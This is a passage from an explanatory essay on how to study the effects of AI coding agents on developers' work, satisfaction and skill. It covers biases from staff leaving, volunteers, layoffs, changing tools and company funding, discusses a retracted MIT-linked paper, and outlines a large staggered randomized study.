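The average rises from 4 to 4.36, although each remaining person's work has become simpler. The juniors' departure raises it by 0.86 and the easier work lowers it by 0.5. A manager who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that AI had let everyone move on to harder problems.

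This concern is realistic because employment of young developers has fallen. A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing the same people before and after. For the 14 people compared this way, the average falls from 4.86 to 4.36.

Average satisfaction can mislead in the same way. Suppose 15 developers rate their jobs 4 out of 5 and another five rate theirs 2, for an average of 3.5. If four of the five less satisfied developers resign and everyone who stays lowers their rating by 0.2 points, the average still rises to about 3.7.

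Following only the people who stay would show their decline, but not what happened to the four who left. If they resigned because AI had taken away the work they enjoyed, the study would leave out the people AI had harmed most. It would also not show whether they had found better jobs elsewhere.

### Volunteers, layoffs, new tools and company research

Volunteers can bias a study in either direction. People who like AI may be keen to answer a survey about it, but METR's second trial had trouble recruiting such people because taking part meant giving up AI. Vella and Blincoe found that 84% felt more productive, but they say this applies only to continuing users, not to everyone who has tried the tools.

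People can also drop out after a trial has begun, and randomly assigned groups stay similar only if the assignment doesn't affect who leaves. Butler and colleagues invited 10,000 engineers. Of these, 228 were eligible and agreed to take part, and 106 completed the study and followed its rules. The final comparison excluded those who had already been using Copilot, which left 35 people who received it and 29 who worked without it. The researchers had balanced the groups by gender, but ten of the remaining 35 were women, compared with three of the 29.

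Layoffs that coincide with the introduction of AI create a different problem. Suppose the clinic's software firm gives agents to half its teams in March and announces job cuts in April. By June, average satisfaction has fallen from 3.8 to 3.4 in the teams with agents and from 3.8 to 3.5 in the others. A before-and-after comparison of the teams with agents would make AI look responsible for the whole fall of 0.4. Comparing the two groups suggests that AI caused about 0.1 of it, and that fear of layoffs or something else affecting every team caused the rest. This estimate is valid only if the cuts affect both groups equally.

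The tools may also change before a study ends. During Vella and Blincoe's six-month study, the average number of AI tools each person used rose from 1.9 to 2.9, and Cursor's share of users grew from 16% to 29%. Their results therefore can't show whether attitudes changed because people gained experience or because they switched to better tools.

Many of the studies come from companies that sell the tools. GitHub surveyed Copilot users, Anthropic studied its own staff, Microsoft ran the Copilot trial and JetBrains provided its customers' logs. A company can influence the results without falsifying anything, for example by asking about time saved but not lost skills, or by not publishing a disappointing study. But companies also have data that outsiders can't easily get, and they sometimes publish unfavourable results. Shen and Tamkin did the Trio trial at Anthropic, and Butler and colleagues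 found that using Copilot didn't make engineers trust its code more.

### A result not to rely on

One prominent paper about AI and satisfaction should be left out of the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted online in November 2024, described scientists at a materials laboratory. According to Futurism, it reported that AI had increased productivity and discoveries but made workers less happy. This would have been important evidence that AI can make skilled people more productive but less satisfied.

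MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the site that hosted the paper to mark it as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both acknowledged in the paper, also said nobody should rely on its findings.

MIT's statement doesn't discuss the satisfaction result or explain what was wrong with the data, because privacy law prevents the university from disclosing the outcome of its review. But MIT lacks confidence in the whole paper, so the result is not evidence that AI makes skilled work less satisfying. Discounting the result doesn't show that AI makes such work more satisfying either.

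### The study that would settle most

A better study would combine several of these designs. Comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't is now difficult, because nearly all professionals use agents and many refuse to give them up. But a group of firms could introduce a new and much more capable agent in stages, randomly assigning teams to get it in January or July while everyone kept their existing tools.

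The firms should assign whole teams, because one person's agent can create more code for colleagues to review. The first six months would show the effect of the new agent compared with the older tools. After July, the study could compare people who had used the agent for different lengths of time, but would no longer have a group without it.

Researchers would need to measure all three outcomes in the same people:

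- **Kind of work:** Task logs would show what each team did, and short daily diaries would cover meetings and other work that leaves no record. Experienced developers who didn't know which teams had the new agent would rate the difficulty of each task and of the part a person did.
- **Satisfaction:** Every three months, developers would answer the same questions about the job as a whole. An outside research group would collect the answers and keep them from managers, who might otherwise hear only praise for an expensive tool.
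- **Skill:** Developers would take tests without AI in January, July and the following January. The tests would cover writing, debugging and reviewing code, with new problems of equal difficulty each time. Separate results for newcomers would show whether they were learning more slowly, even if their scores were rising.

The researchers would also have to stay in touch with everyone who left, ask why they left, and keep measuring their satisfaction and skills. The results would then still include someone who resigned because she hated directing AI agents. The researchers would need hiring records too, because a survey of a firm's current and former developers leaves out juniors it never hired.

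The study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two equal groups, and more if researchers assigned whole teams rather than individuals. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require about a quarter as many. Fan similarly concludes that a proposed study linking students' records of AI use to later tests taken without AI would need thousands of participants to detect effects of this size.

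Firms that agreed to take part might treat developers unusually well, and results from one year might not apply to the next generation of agents. The researchers could partly address the second problem by keeping the same people and tests, and staggering access again whenever a much better agent appeared.
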